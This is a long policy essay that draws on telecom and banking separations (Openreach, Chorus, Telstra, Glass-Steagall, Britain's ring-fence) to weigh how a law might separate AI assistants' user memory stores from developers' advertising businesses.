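The largest penalties under these rules concern mobile phones' locations. Wireless Estimator's *Supreme Court rules 8-1* describes how the four largest mobile companies sold access to customers' locations to aggregators, who resold it to other businesses. A sheriff in Missouri used one of the resulting services to track people without a court order. In 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon nearly $47 million, and Sprint, which T-Mobile had bought, $12 million. AT&T's fine equaled roughly four hours of its revenue that year, which was about $122 billion.

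AT&T and Verizon paid their fines but argued in court that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial. Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold the FCC's power to issue such fines, as Whitehurst (2026) reported in *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies*.

The ruling also helped the companies, because the court reasoned that an FCC fine doesn't oblige a company to pay. According to Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Authority to Levy Fines Against Cellphone Carriers* (2026), the money becomes legally due only after a jury trial and any appeals, so a company can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department to sue. As Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Fine Powers* explains, the court also accepted that the Communications Act prevents the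 FCC from holding unpaid fines against companies.

The docket of the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2025) records that the court upheld the judgment against Verizon and sent AT&T's case back to a lower court. The Supreme Court did not order a refund for either company and expressed no view on whether they deserved one. The press exposed the sheriff's searches in 2018, so it took eight years to settle whether the FCC could issue the fines. A developer deciding whether to misuse its users' memories might reasonably expect a similar wait. Fines of this size would hardly affect that decision unless they grew with the profit from misuse.

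### What a memory rule could borrow

A rule on assistants' memories would have most in common with Section 222, which governs how a company uses what it knows about a person. Computer II and the break-up were meant to stop a company from favouring its own services, and a company can satisfy that kind of rule by treating everyone equally. OpenAI could do so by letting every rival assistant read the note about a user's divorce, but then more companies would know about it. Under the principle in Section 222, a developer could use a user's vegetarian diet to suggest lunches but would need her permission before using it to sell her a meal kit. The People-First Chatbot Act contains a similar limit.

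The location-data case also shows the risk of relying on separate ownership. The aggregators were separate from the mobile companies, yet people's locations still reached a sheriff who had no court order. An independent memory company that sold access would need limits on whom it could supply and for what purpose, and regular checks on how its customers used the information.

The evidence on equipment purchases still somewhat supports separate ownership. If a memory company's owners have no stake in a developer, its managers have less reason to approve a request for "anything about her mood and spending this month". Section 222 leaves such decisions to the company that stands to profit from them. A memory law could combine the two approaches by having an independent company decide what to release and by limiting how the developer may use it.

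That rule would be harder to enforce against an assistant than against a telephone company. Telephone billing and marketing are usually separate jobs with separate computer systems, so an inspector can check whether a calling record has passed between them. An assistant can help a user and market to her in the same reply. If it tells our vegetarian that a certain meal kit would suit her small freezer, the inspector has to work out whether it would have given that advice if the developer weren't paid for it.

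## Telephone networks separated from retail sales: Britain, New Zealand, Australia and others

Regulators outside the United States have also split telephone companies, mostly because of the lines that run into customers' homes. In much of Britain, only BT, the former state monopoly, owned such lines. Companies such as Sky and TalkTalk rented them to sell telephone and broadband service, while competing with BT for the same customers.

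BT could therefore harm these rivals without refusing to serve them. If BT took a week to repair a TalkTalk customer's line but two days to repair its own customer's, most people would blame TalkTalk for the delay. The economics consultancy Oxera (2018) cites studies in which companies in this position tended to shut out rivals unless a regulator stopped them. Countries tried to prevent this with remedies that varied widely in strength.

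| Where and when | Degree of separation | Who owned the network afterwards | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2006 | Functional | BT | New rules on equal access |
| New Zealand, 2008 | Functional | Telecom, the former monopoly | Telecom was extending fibre to street cabinets |
| Czech Republic, 2015 | Legal, in effect | A new company with the same controlling shareholder | That shareholder had only just taken over |
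| Britain, 2017 | Legal | BT | Rivals began building their own fibre networks |
| New Zealand, 2011 | Ownership | Chorus, a company with its own shareholders | The state helped to pay for fibre |
| Australia, 2012 to 2020 | Ownership, by replacing the old network | The state | The state built a new national network |

These splits are useful here because regulators watched how managers behaved when they ran one business for an owner that also had another. In Britain, regulators watched this for twenty years. None of the splits was meant to prevent manipulation.

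### Britain's first attempt

In 2005 Ofcom found that BT was giving its rivals inferior products and taking too long to develop new ones. BT avoided a referral to the competition authorities by promising to reorganise. In January 2006 it put its local network into a new division, Openreach, whose senior managers had incentives tied to Openreach's work instead of the whole group's. BT also promised "equivalence of inputs", meaning that rivals would get the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same price and through the same ordering process.

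Rivals' access improved a great deal. Ofcom's *Strengthening Openreach's strategic and operational independence* (2016) reports that competitors using "unbundled" lines had 2% of British broadband connections in 2005 and 40% ten years later, while broadband take-up rose from 31% to 78%. On an unbundled line, a rival installs its own equipment in BT's exchange and rents only the copper wire. Separation can't explain all of this growth, because a separate rule required unbundling and broadband was spreading in most rich countries. France also had strong competitors on unbundled lines, though Oxera lists it with Spain and the Netherlands among the countries that considered separation but did not impose it.

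BT said it spent about £1 billion physically separating computer systems in the reorganisation. Ofcom noted in 2016 that companies could increasingly separate systems by controlling who could access what, without moving everything to different machines. Access controls would probably work for a memory store too, so BT's £1 billion is a poor guide to the cost of separating one.

Equal treatment also did not guarantee good service. Ofcom had expected that BT's retail business would demand good service from Openreach and that other providers would then get it too. In February 2016 Ofcom concluded that the service had too often been "equivalently poor for all providers". In 2012/13 Openreach completed only 60% of repairs to unbundled lines on time, and in 2014 it changed the installation date on more than 70% of orders for high-speed business connections. Ofcom introduced minimum standards for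 repairs in July 2014, and by the end of 2015 Openreach was completing 76% on time.

Ofcom's *Volume 5 quality of service* keeps minimum standards in the rules for 2026 to 2031, long after the separation became stricter. A law on assistants' memories would need similar standards, because a memory company could treat every developer equally while letting all of its users' records go out of date.

### What the common owner still decided

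By 2016 Ofcom thought equal access had largely solved the problem it was designed for. But the equal access rules applied only to products Openreach had already decided to offer. BT's board still approved Openreach's annual plan and any single investment above £75 million. BT's research department, not Openreach, did most of the work on major new technology.

In January 2015, for example, BT announced that it would speed up broadband with a technology that reuses its copper wires. It did not formally consult the industry until later that year, although the choice would determine what Sky and TalkTalk could sell for the next decade.

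A small calculation shows why an owner with two businesses might reject a good investment. Suppose a new fibre product would earn Openreach £20 million a year, but would also help rivals take customers worth £30 million a year from BT's retail business. For the group,

gain = £20 million − £30 million = −£10 million

so BT turns it down. An owner with no retail business would gain £20 million and go ahead. These numbers are invented, but Ofcom described the same incentive. Equivalence of inputs can't help in such a case, because BT treats everyone alike when nobody gets the product.

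A memory unit owned by a developer could face the same choice. Suppose the unit wants to build a filter that withholds entries about users' weaknesses unless the users ask for them. Users might pay a little extra for the filter, making it profitable for the unit. But if it cost the developer more in advertising revenue than the unit earned, the group would make more money by not building it. The unit's managers could then follow every rule on data and still not offer this protection to users who wanted it.

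### Legal separation and how Ofcom monitors it

In July 2016 Ofcom proposed making Openreach a company in its own right, with a duty to serve all its customers equally. Most of its directors would have no connection with BT, though BT would appoint them after consulting Ofcom. Openreach could discuss investment ideas with BT's rivals in confidence. BT would set Openreach's total budget and keep its profits.

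Ofcom did not make BT sell Openreach, largely because of the cost. BT's pension scheme relied on Openreach's income and assets, and its trustees might have demanded large payments from BT if the scheme lost that support. Ofcom kept a full split as an option if legal separation failed.

BT (2016) replied that the existing arrangement had already produced strong results for consumers. In November Ofcom began formal steps to impose the change, saying that BT's voluntary offers did not meet its concerns. Ofcom's *BT agrees to legal separation of Openreach* (2017) records that BT agreed to the change the following March. BT had finished moving staff into the new company by October 2018.

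Compliance offices at BT and Openreach now look for breaches of the commitments, and a unit at Ofcom reviews what they find. According to BT (2025), in the year to March 2025 Openreach approved 104 commercial papers and passed only three to BT for a decision. BT recorded three trivial breaches, all by email. In one, a security director sent BT's top executives, including the heads of its two retail businesses, an incident summary that showed how many of each rival's customers had lost service.

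BT received no formal complaints that year and took this as a sign of satisfaction, but it could also mean that rivals prefer to complain to Ofcom. According to ISPreview's *Ofcom Publishes 2025 UK Report on Openreach's Independence* (2025), some companies raised concerns with the regulator about how Openreach was closing telephone exchanges and building fibre, though they did not object to the arrangements as a whole. Ofcom opened no new formal investigations.

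This is a fairly good record, but the breach count measures carelessness better than favouritism. A manager who wanted to help BT's retail business could delay a project that mattered to Sky, and the delay would leave much less evidence than an email to the wrong people. Ofcom tries to catch this by asking Openreach's customers how it treats them and monitoring how it makes decisions. BT's competitors also help, as they have lawyers, engineers and a strong interest in finding fault.

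Full-fibre broadband, which runs fibre all the way into a building, has spread widely in Britain since the legal separation. It was available to 6% of homes in 2018 and to more than 60% by September 2024, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring Openreach's independence* (2024). Openreach's own fibre had reached 23.5 million premises by September 2026, under a programme costing BT about £15 billion.

Separation may have helped get fibre built, but there are other good explanations. Ofcom made it easier for competitors to run fibre through Openreach's underground ducts and along its poles. By January 2025, 74% of premises had a choice of at least two networks, so BT risked losing customers if it didn't build. The government also subsidised fibre in places where no company would have built it otherwise.

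Openreach still has its own reasons to keep competitors out. In 2026 it planned to give internet providers £35 back on each new fibre connection and up to £9.50 a month off the rental for up to 30 months. Jackson (2026), in *Ofcom set precedent by banning price cut on Openreach's UK broadband lines*, reports that Ofcom blocked the offer in September. The regulator thought Openreach had aimed it at customers rival networks needed, and that those networks might not recover their costs if they matched it.

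BT's retail business had little to do with that dispute. Openreach would have had the same reason to offer the discount under different owners. A memory company could do the same to other memory companies, even if no developer owned any of its shares.

Openreach was still a legally separate company within BT in November 2026, when it announced the new round of board changes described in *Openreach Chairman Mike McTighe steps down as UK Board gets reshuffled* (Jackson, 2026). Ofcom has not used its option to separate Openreach from BT completely.

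### New Zealand changes the owner

New Zealand tried two degrees of separation on the same company within four years. On 31 March 2008 Telecom, the former monopoly, began running its network, wholesale and retail businesses as separate units. The New Zealand Government's *Telecom separation now a fact* (2008) says the aim was to increase competition, innovation and investment. Telecom set up an oversight group, which reported possible breaches to the company's board and to the regulator, the Commerce Commission.

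Investment rose, at least for a while. The Commerce Commission's *2011 Annual Telecommunications Monitoring Report* (2012) puts the whole industry's investment at NZ$0.92 billion in 2005/06, NZ$1.69 billion in 2008/09 and NZ$1.24 billion in 2010/11. However, Telecom accounted for NZ$1.21 billion of the 2008/09 peak, and a considerable part of that went on carrying out the separation and on fibre to 3,600 roadside cabinets. Comparing total investment before and after separation would therefore count part of its cost as a benefit.

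Public money led to the second split. The government had set aside NZ$1.5 billion to bring fibre to 75% of New Zealanders, and it wanted partners that did not also sell broadband to the public. Telecom agreed to give up its network company, Chorus, which the government then chose as its partner in 24 of 33 regions, according to Converge Digest. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the state would invest up to NZ$929 million in Chorus's part of the fibre network.

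Telecom's shareholders had good reason to accept the split. An independent report by the advisory firm Grant Samuel, summarised by RNZ (2011), estimated that they would be NZ$500 million better off, mainly because the state's investment acted like a subsidy and they would avoid competing with a second fibre network. New Zealand is therefore a poor test of what would happen if a government ordered a developer to give up its memory store and offered nothing in return.

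When Telecom and Chorus separated in late 2011, Telecom gave all its Chorus shares to its own shareholders. At first the same people owned both companies, and someone with equal stakes in each would still have gained from decisions that benefited the two combined. Ownership could diverge only as people traded the shares. A law that separated memory from developers in this way might need to limit how much one investor could hold of both a memory company and a developer.

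*NZ regulator happy with outcome of Telecom split* (McBeth, March 2012) reports that Ross Patterson, New Zealand's telecommunications commissioner, called the split a "game changer" and said the companies no longer had an economic incentive to push out rivals. Patterson was speaking only three months after the split, so he was judging the companies' incentives and not yet their behaviour.

Some ties between Chorus and Telecom remained. Chorus expected to depend on Telecom for about 84% of its business (Computerworld New Zealand, *Despite risks independent report recommends Telecom demerger*). The two companies also kept sharing some systems under commercial contracts, to avoid rebuilding them for old copper services. The Commission supervised these contracts and had to make more than 400 substantive amendments to the terms on which rivals used the network (Commerce Commission, 2011).

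New Zealand got its fibre, and the programme later expanded well beyond its first target. But state funding makes it hard to tell how much the change of owner contributed. Chorus still owned the only fixed network in many places, so since 2022 the Commission has limited how much revenue Chorus can earn from fibre.

### Australia replaces the network

Australia dealt with the same problem by building a new network. A state-owned company, now called NBN Co, would provide lines to every retailer and sell nothing to households. In February 2012 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) accepted a plan under which Telstra, the former monopoly, would move its customers to the new network. PYMNTS's *Telstra submits revised structural separation undertaking to the ACCC* values the deal between Telstra and NBN Co at $11.7 billion.

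Telstra separated area by area, as it stopped selling broadband over its own copper and cable. The ACCC's *Telstra's structural separation undertaking* dates the new network's completion to 1 July 2020. Until then Telstra had to offer rivals equivalent prices and keep their information away from its retail staff.

Telstra found the second promise hard to keep. It had not designed its older computer systems to hide wholesale customers' information from its retail business, and it did not finish fixing them until October 2016, according to *Telstra completes structural separation compliance program* (Bushell-Embling, 2016). Meanwhile, the ACCC reported a small number of cases in which Telstra had failed to protect that information. A developer that has mixed memories, chat logs and advertising data for years could easily need as long to separate them. A law would have to specify what the developer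 may do with the data in the meantime.

Supervision of Telstra's separation has continued after the main work ended. The ACCC's *Telstra's structural separation undertakings* lists reports on breaches up to June 2025. In February 2025, Telstra asked to simplify its reporting and abolish its Director of Equivalence, the official responsible for equal treatment. The ACCC accepted a revised set of changes in June (ACCC's *Variation approved for SSU and Migration Plan* (2025)).

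Newer networks face similar rules. In March 2025 the ACCC took its first enforcement action under them, against TPG, another telephone and internet company. TPG had let wholesale staff into its retail offices unaccompanied. The penalty was A$75,120 (Maddocks), which would hardly trouble a large company, but the breach was easy to define and prove. An equivalent rule for developers might keep the memory team out of the advertising team's offices, but it would not stop facts from passing between their computer systems.

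The Australian case can't show whether separation encourages private investment, because the state built the network. The closest equivalent for assistants would be a public memory store that every developer had to use. The government would have no assistant of its own to favour, but it would hold an intimate record of almost everyone.

### Splits that left an owner in common

The Czech split was voluntary. In 2014 the investment group PPF bought control of the country's former telephone monopoly, then called O2 Czech Republic. The following year O2 moved its network into a new company, CETIN, and gave CETIN's shares to its own shareholders. PPF therefore controlled both the company that owned the lines and the largest company that rented them.

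Like Chorus, CETIN had its own shares and no retail customers. But Chorus's shares were widely held, while PPF controlled both CETIN and O2 and would gain if CETIN favoured O2 over other internet providers. An AI developer's founder could create the same arrangement by giving every shareholder shares in a new memory company and keeping control of both companies. A law would therefore have to define separate ownership by who controls each company, since a rule that only prevented one company from owning the other would permit this arrangement.

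In Sweden, the former monopoly Telia put its network into a subsidiary called Skanova in 2008. Ofcom, which looked at foreign examples before deciding on Openreach, found that Telia and Skanova still shared information, systems and staff, and that Telia appointed all of Skanova's directors. Separation went further in Singapore, where SingTel put its ducts and exchanges into a trust whose board had a majority of independent members. When the trust's manager took over the national fibre network in 2013, competitors doubted that it would be neutral, and Singapore's regulator ordered SingTel to reduce its stake in the trust to below 25% by 2018.

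European electricity regulation moved in the same direction. In 2003 the European Union required companies that both generated and transmitted power to move transmission into a legally separate company. By 2007 the European Commission had concluded that this did not do enough to prevent discrimination. A 2009 law made companies choose between selling the network and accepting much tighter rules on who ran it.

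### Comparing countries

Critics of separation wrote several of the studies that compare countries. In *Vertical Separation of Telecommunications Networks*, the economists Robert Crandall, Jeffrey Eisenach and Robert Litan examined the five OECD countries that had separated their networks since 2002: Australia, Italy, New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They reviewed earlier research on companies that combine supply and retail, then looked at early figures for broadband take-up and investment. They were sceptical that mandatory separation had improved either.

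Five countries are too few to settle the question, especially as their separations differed so much. Skanova's separation was mostly formal, while Openreach had its own managers and systems. The study dates from about 2009, when New Zealand's first split was roughly a year old and companies were still paying to reorganise. The study is stronger evidence against early claims of success than for the claim that separation fails.

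*Did Separating Openreach from British Telecom Benefit Consumers*, an article in the journal *World Competition*, compares British investment with that of similar countries, and actual British demand for broadband with the demand a statistical model predicted. It concludes that functional separation lowered prices in the short run but reduced investment and customer satisfaction, and that demand was lower than predicted.

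Ofcom's figures partly support this. In 2016 full fibre reached 2% of British premises, compared with 60% or more in the leading countries. But Ofcom also controlled many of Openreach's prices, and low prices can discourage investment whoever owns the network. Fibre construction increased rapidly after 2018, under a stricter form of separation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that separation by itself prevents investment, although competition from new networks could have outweighed any harm from separation.

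Companies paid for some of the other arguments, and each favoured the conclusion that suited its business. TELUS, a Canadian operator that owned a network, filed an expert report disputing the claim that separation in Britain had not harmed investment. Vodafone, which competed with BT, submitted a paper to Ofcom that praised New Zealand's split for encouraging investment and reducing the need for complex rules. Both relied on evidence from countries where several things had changed at once.

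Some evidence also comes from countries that split local service from international calls while privatising their telephone companies. Mandatory separation there was associated with fewer fixed lines and less use of international calls, possibly because two monopolies each added a mark-up. This split differs from Openreach's, but it would be relevant to a memory company with a monopoly.

### Why a memory is harder to separate than a line

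A telephone line works the same way whatever people say over it, so Openreach can offer every retailer the same product without having to understand the calls. An inspector can then compare how many days Openreach takes to repair a Sky customer's line and a BT customer's.

Unlike a telephone network, a memory company should give different customers different things. If a recipe assistant and a budgeting assistant both request entries about our vegetarian's week, the company might tell the first that she is cooking for her diabetic mother and the second that her rent has gone up. To detect favouritism, a regulator would have to decide what each assistant needed for each request, rather than check whether both received the same facts.

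The memory company would have to make those decisions too, millions of times a day. It would probably need a capable language model, and might have to rent one from a developer it was supposed to be independent of. Openreach has never depended on BT's retail business in this way, because it doesn't need to interpret customers' phone calls. The memory company could run an openly available model instead, but would then have to maintain it and pay for the computing.

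A barrier around user memory also has to let some information through, because an assistant can't tailor its help to our vegetarian without facts about her. BT's retail staff, by contrast, can do their jobs without knowing anything about Sky's customers, so the barrier between them and Openreach can be almost complete, and an email that crosses it is plainly a mistake.

Monitoring would also be weaker. Ofcom hears about Openreach's failings from large companies that measure its repair times and lose money when repairs are late, but a user may never realise that her assistant has manipulated her. Rival developers would complain if the memory company gave them fewer facts than it gave OpenAI, but they would have little reason to complain if it gave all of them too many.

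## Banks separated from securities trading: Glass-Steagall and Britain's ring-fence

The US Congress separated banks from the securities business in 1933 partly because banks might use private knowledge against their own customers. That concern is much closer to the worry about AI assistants than the main reason regulators separated telephone networks, which was to protect competitors. Britain's ring-fence, in full force since 2019, also separates everyday banking from trading, but its purpose is to stop losses from spreading.

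### The charge against the banks

Commercial banks take deposits and make loans. Investment houses help companies raise money by *underwriting* securities, which means taking on a new issue of bonds or shares and selling it to investors. Before 1933 an American commercial bank could do both.

A lender sees accounts that the public doesn't. Stanford Business School's *New Argument for Freeing Banks*, a press release on the work of the economist Manju Puri, describes the resulting fear, that banks could underwrite securities they privately knew to be bad. Suppose a bank has lent $1 million to a shoe factory, and the accounts show that the factory is failing. If it closes, the bank expects to recover $400,000. Instead, the bank sells $1.1 million of the factory's bonds to the public for a 2% fee, and the factory uses the proceeds to repay the loan. The bank gains

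$600,000 + $22,000 = $622,000

and the people who bought the bonds bear the loss when the factory closes.

Drucker and Puri (2006), in their research survey *Banks in Capital Markets*, describe two other possible abuses. A bank could lend money to investors on condition that they used it to prop up the price of a new issue. It could also threaten to cut off a company's credit unless the company hired the bank as its underwriter.

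After the stock market crash of 1929, the Senate's Pecora Committee examined alleged abuses at banks' securities businesses, particularly the National City Company and Chase Securities Corporation. Congress then passed the Glass-Steagall Act, which barred commercial banks from most securities underwriting. People who want to break up technology companies, including Representative Pramila Jayapal, still cite the law.

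The same private knowledge could also help investors. A bank that has watched a small company repay its loans for ten years can vouch for it better than a stranger can, which economists call *certification*. A bank also risks its reputation if it sells bad bonds, because investors who catch it will pay less for whatever it sells next. In the shoe factory example, the trick is profitable only if the bank expects to lose less than $622,000 of future business. In theory, then, banks could either help or hurt investors, and economists have used old bond records to find out which was more common.

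### How the banks' bonds turned out

If banks were unloading bad loans on the public, the bonds they sold should have failed more often than similar bonds from investment houses. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this with industrial bonds issued in the first quarter of each year from 1921 to 1929. They paired each bond sold by a commercial bank's affiliate with an investment-house bond issued within six months of it, with the same credit rating, a similar size and maturity, and the same terms for conversion into shares. This gave 121 pairs.

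By the end of 1940, 32% of the investment houses' bonds had defaulted, compared with 23% of the banks' bonds. By value, the figures were about 28% and 11%. The first gap comes from roughly 39 defaults against 28, so it could be partly luck. But the investment houses' bonds also defaulted earlier, and the difference was statistically significant in a test that took timing into account. It was largest among lower-rated bonds, where a dishonest bank would have had the most to hide.

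Other researchers reached similar conclusions. Ang and Richardson compared 647 bonds from 1926 to 1930 and found similar default rates for the two kinds of seller, though they did not adjust for differences between the companies. Puri studied industrial issues from January 1927 to September 1929 and found that the banks' issues defaulted less often. She also found that securities sold by the two banks at the centre of the Senate inquiry defaulted significantly more often than those sold by other banks. The senators may have been right about those two banks but wrong to assume that the others behaved the same way.

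Puri found that investors at the time accepted lower yields on banks' issues than on comparable issues from investment houses. A bond's *yield* is the annual return a buyer gets at the price paid, so a lower yield means that investors paid more. The difference in yields was greatest where private knowledge mattered most, as with new issues, riskier bonds and preferred shares, whose owners are paid after bondholders if a company fails. It was small for foreign governments' bonds, about which banks could learn little from lending.

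Together, the higher prices and lower default rates suggest that investors paid more because the bonds were better. Higher prices alone could mean that banks had fooled trusting customers into overpaying. Puri co-wrote the survey that judges this evidence convincing, so its verdict isn't independent, but Kroszner and Rajan's results on defaults support the same conclusion.

Banks may still have been tempted to mislead buyers. Kroszner and Rajan conclude that the public appears to have allowed for the possibility of a conflict of interest. If so, a bank that wanted a good price had to show that its bonds were sound. Bond buyers in the 1920s had credit ratings, could compare sellers, and eventually learned which bonds had failed, while a user asking an assistant about a pension has much less information for judging the answer.

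### Did a separate company earn more trust?

Before 1933, some banks ran their securities business through an internal department, while others set up an affiliate, a separately incorporated company with its own capital and board. The affiliate belonged to the same group as the bank, so it is an example of legal separation without a change of owner.

Kroszner and Rajan (1995), in *Organization Structure and Credibility*, compared bonds sold by banks' internal departments with bonds sold by their affiliates. The internal departments' bonds seemed to be of higher quality and from stronger companies, yet investors paid less for them. In the version published in 1997, which covers 422 industrial bonds from 1925 to 1929, affiliates' bonds had yields 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points lower after adjusting for other differences. A company borrowing $10 million would therefore have saved $12,000 to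 $23,000 a year by selling its bonds through an affiliate.

Kroszner and Rajan think investors trusted securities affiliates more because they were further from the bank's loan officers. Their evidence includes signs that bank managers worried about how it looked to combine lending with securities business. Banks moved strongly towards affiliates during the 1920s, and regulation doesn't seem to explain why. Banks apparently chose to separate the two businesses because customers would pay for the separation.

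This is the best historical evidence that even a weak form of separation can be useful. It also gives some support to voluntary barriers like the one OpenAI has put between advertising and ChatGPT's answers. A developer that depends on trust has its own reason to build a barrier if users can tell which assistants have one and choose accordingly.

This result isn't secure, however, because Puri made a similar comparison and found the opposite. In her data, investors paid significantly more for bonds from internal departments than for those from investment houses, but not for bonds from affiliates. The studies used different samples and methods, and Drucker and Puri say more research is needed. Both results could reflect real effects of separation, since an affiliate that knows less about its parent bank's borrowers is less able to deceive investors but also less able to vouch for a good company.

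Prices also measure only what investors believed. The National City Company and Chase Securities Corporation, the sellers at the centre of the Senate inquiry, were both affiliates, and having a separate board evidently didn't prevent their poor record. AT&T's local companies likewise favoured their sister equipment company, although it was legally separate. A developer that put users' memories in a subsidiary could win users' confidence and be no less likely to exploit them.

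### How the barrier came down

Glass-Steagall barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in underwriting and selling securities. In 1987 the US Federal Reserve began allowing banking groups to own subsidiaries that did a small amount of this work, reasoning that such subsidiaries were not "engaged principally" in it. Over the next twelve years, the Fed let them do more and more of it.

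| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Banking groups may set up securities subsidiaries, which can earn up to 5% of their revenue from the restricted business |
| 1989 | The subsidiaries may underwrite corporate bonds, and the cap rises to 10% |
| 1990 | They may underwrite shares |
| December 1996 | The cap rises to 25% |
| 1997 | The Federal Reserve removes most of the internal barriers between the subsidiaries and their parent groups |
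| November 1999 | Congress lets banks and securities firms belong to the same group without a cap |

The cap was weaker than it looks because it was a share of a subsidiary's total revenue, including revenue from permitted work such as underwriting government bonds. Under the 5% rule, a subsidiary that earned $950 million from permitted work could earn $50 million from corporate bonds, and more if its permitted business grew.

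The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 repealed only part of Glass-Steagall. A deposit-taking bank still could not underwrite most corporate securities itself, but a sister company could.

A memory law could erode in the same way if it relied on words like "principally" or "primarily". If it banned developers from owning any company "primarily engaged" in storing user memories, a developer could put the memory store into a large cloud-computing subsidiary, where it would be a small part of the business. A rule that applied to the records, whatever else their holder did, would be harder to evade.

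### What happened after banks returned

The gradual relaxation let economists test the old charge again with better data. In *Bank Underwriting of Debt Securities*, Gande, Puri and colleagues studied bonds issued between January 1993 and March 1995, when the subsidiaries still operated behind barriers. They looked closely at companies issuing bonds to repay bank loans, because a bank would be most tempted to hide bad news in those cases. Yields on these bonds gave no sign that investors suspected a conflict of interest. Among lower-rated bonds in general, investors accepted lower yields when the underwriter's group had also lent to the company.

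Later defaults make this less reassuring. Focarelli and Pozzolo examined more than 5,000 securities issued from 1991 to 1999 and counted defaults between 2000 and 2002. On average, banks' issues defaulted about as often as investment houses', but their lower-rated issues defaulted more often. Focarelli and Pozzolo could not rule out that banks had sold weak companies' bonds to naïve investors. Gande and colleagues had found investors paying extra for banks' lower-rated bonds, so some of that trust may have been misplaced. The two studies cover different periods, though, and many companies that borrowed in the late 1990s ran into trouble for reasons that no lender foresaw.

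Drucker and Puri describe research on 306 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1998 and 2000. Over two years, companies whose own lender handled the sale performed no better or worse than the others. The well-known scandals of the period involved a different conflict of interest, between banks' share recommendations and their underwriting, and regulators responded with rules on analysts.

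#### Cheaper finance, but not for everyone

Competition from banks reduced the cost of selling bonds. A study of 2,992 bond issues from 1985 to 1996 found that underwriting fees fell after banks entered the market in 1989, and fell most for the smaller and riskier issues in which banks gained the largest share. Fees for selling shares, a market banks had barely entered, did not fall similarly.

Companies that hired their own lender as underwriter also paid less, by about 10 basis points for bonds ($100,000 on a $100 million issue) and 18 to 46 for later sales of shares, probably because the bank didn't have to pay to investigate the company twice. Companies were also more likely to choose their lender as underwriter. They may have wanted the discount, or the bank may have used its control over their credit to pressure them. The discounts make pressure less likely as a general explanation.

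The benefits did not reach every borrower. According to *The Real Effects of Universal Banking*, companies borrowed and invested less after their main bank gained more underwriting capacity, and this decline came from companies without a credit rating. Banks may have shifted their focus to large clients that would pay underwriting fees. An assistant that started to earn commissions might similarly neglect its less profitable users, without manipulating anyone.

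Neuhann and Saidi (2018), in *Do Universal Banks Finance Riskier but More Productive Firms?*, found that combining banking with securities business also allowed banks to finance firms whose fortunes were 14% more volatile. Those firms' productivity rose by a lasting 3%. Neuhann and Saidi attribute these effects to banks using what they learned about a client in one service to provide others. If they are right, Glass-Steagall had been preventing a useful exchange of information as well as a dangerous one. Memory presents the same difficulty, because an assistant uses the same entry about a user's finances to help her budget and to judge what she might buy.

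#### The dispute over 2008

Many people blamed the repeal of Glass-Steagall for the 2008 financial crisis. McDonald (2016), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes the journalist Robert Kuttner, who told Congress that repeal had let "super-banks" re-create the conflicts of interest of the 1920s by making loans, packaging them as securities and selling them on. McDonald disputes that repeal caused the crisis. Michel (2016), in *The Glass–Steagall Act*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that Congress had little evidence for separating the two businesses, and that before 1933 banks with securities businesses were in no worse condition than specialised banks.

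Both think tanks generally favour less regulation, but the basic facts support them on the main point. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the most important failures, were investment banks that would have been legal under Glass-Steagall. Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail, was mostly a mortgage lender. Citigroup fits Kuttner's account better, since it combined commercial banking with securities trading and needed a government rescue.

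Repeal may still have contributed indirectly to the crisis. Chen, Lee and colleagues, in *Less Bank Regulation, More Nonbank Lending*, find that it helped nonbank institutions enter the market for large shared loans during the boom before 2008. These investors were more willing to buy pieces of a loan from a bank that also sold the borrower other services, because the bank had its own reasons to keep monitoring the borrower. Their entry made credit easier to obtain, but the finding doesn't establish how much this contributed to the crisis.

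The mortgage market before 2008 also shows why separating companies may not protect their customers. Investment banks without large deposit businesses sold bad mortgage securities too. They earned fees for each deal and passed most of the risk to the buyers, so they had the same incentive to overlook bad loans whether or not they had made the loans themselves.

### Britain's ring-fence

Britain chose a form of legal separation after the same crisis. The Independent Commission on Banking proposed it in 2011, Parliament passed the law in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019. The law originally covered banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. Five groups now have ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

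The ring-fenced bank holds the deposits of households and small businesses and provides their overdrafts. It may also lend to companies and sell them simple products for managing risk, such as protection against changes in exchange rates. Investment banking and most lending to other financial companies must be done outside it, usually in a sister bank with the same parent company.

The ring-fencing rules are meant to keep the everyday bank running if the trading business collapses, so that the government doesn't have to rescue both. They aren't designed to make banks sell honestly, so a ring-fenced bank could comply with all of them and still talk a customer into an expensive loan she didn't need.

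#### Costs and side effects

The law required an independent review, which a panel led by Keith Skeoch, a former fund-management executive, completed in March 2022. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022) found that banks had spent roughly what officials had estimated on the change and on compliance. That comparison excludes other costs, including what customers pay when a bank can no longer fund their loans with cheap deposits.

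HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) cites research that, between 2010 and 2019, retail deposits cost these banks about 70 basis points less than money raised on financial markets. On a loan of £10 million, that is £70,000 a year. A growing company that needs a product the ring-fenced bank can't offer may have to move to the sister bank, and might pay some or all of this difference.

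Separation also affected markets it was not meant to change. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* explains that deposits that had helped fund investment banking became available for retail activities such as lending. The large banks put more of this money into mortgages, which gave households more credit but took business from smaller lenders. Those lenders then turned to riskier mortgages with higher returns. Outside the ring-fence, banks cut back on large loans shared among several lenders.

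The independent review panel found less change. Ring-fenced banks' share of the mortgage market stayed at about 69%, almost unchanged, in the three years to mid-2020. The panel noted research attributing about a tenth of the fall in mortgage lenders' margins between 2013 and 2019 to ring-fencing, but concluded that the effect was minor at most. These findings are compatible, because the market share could stay level if ring-fencing pushed it up while something else pushed it down. The pandemic makes later figures even harder to interpret. By September 2021 the five largest ring-fenced banks held £120 billion more in ready funds than their own targets required, three times the surplus before the pandemic, but lenders outside the regime had also built up a surplus.

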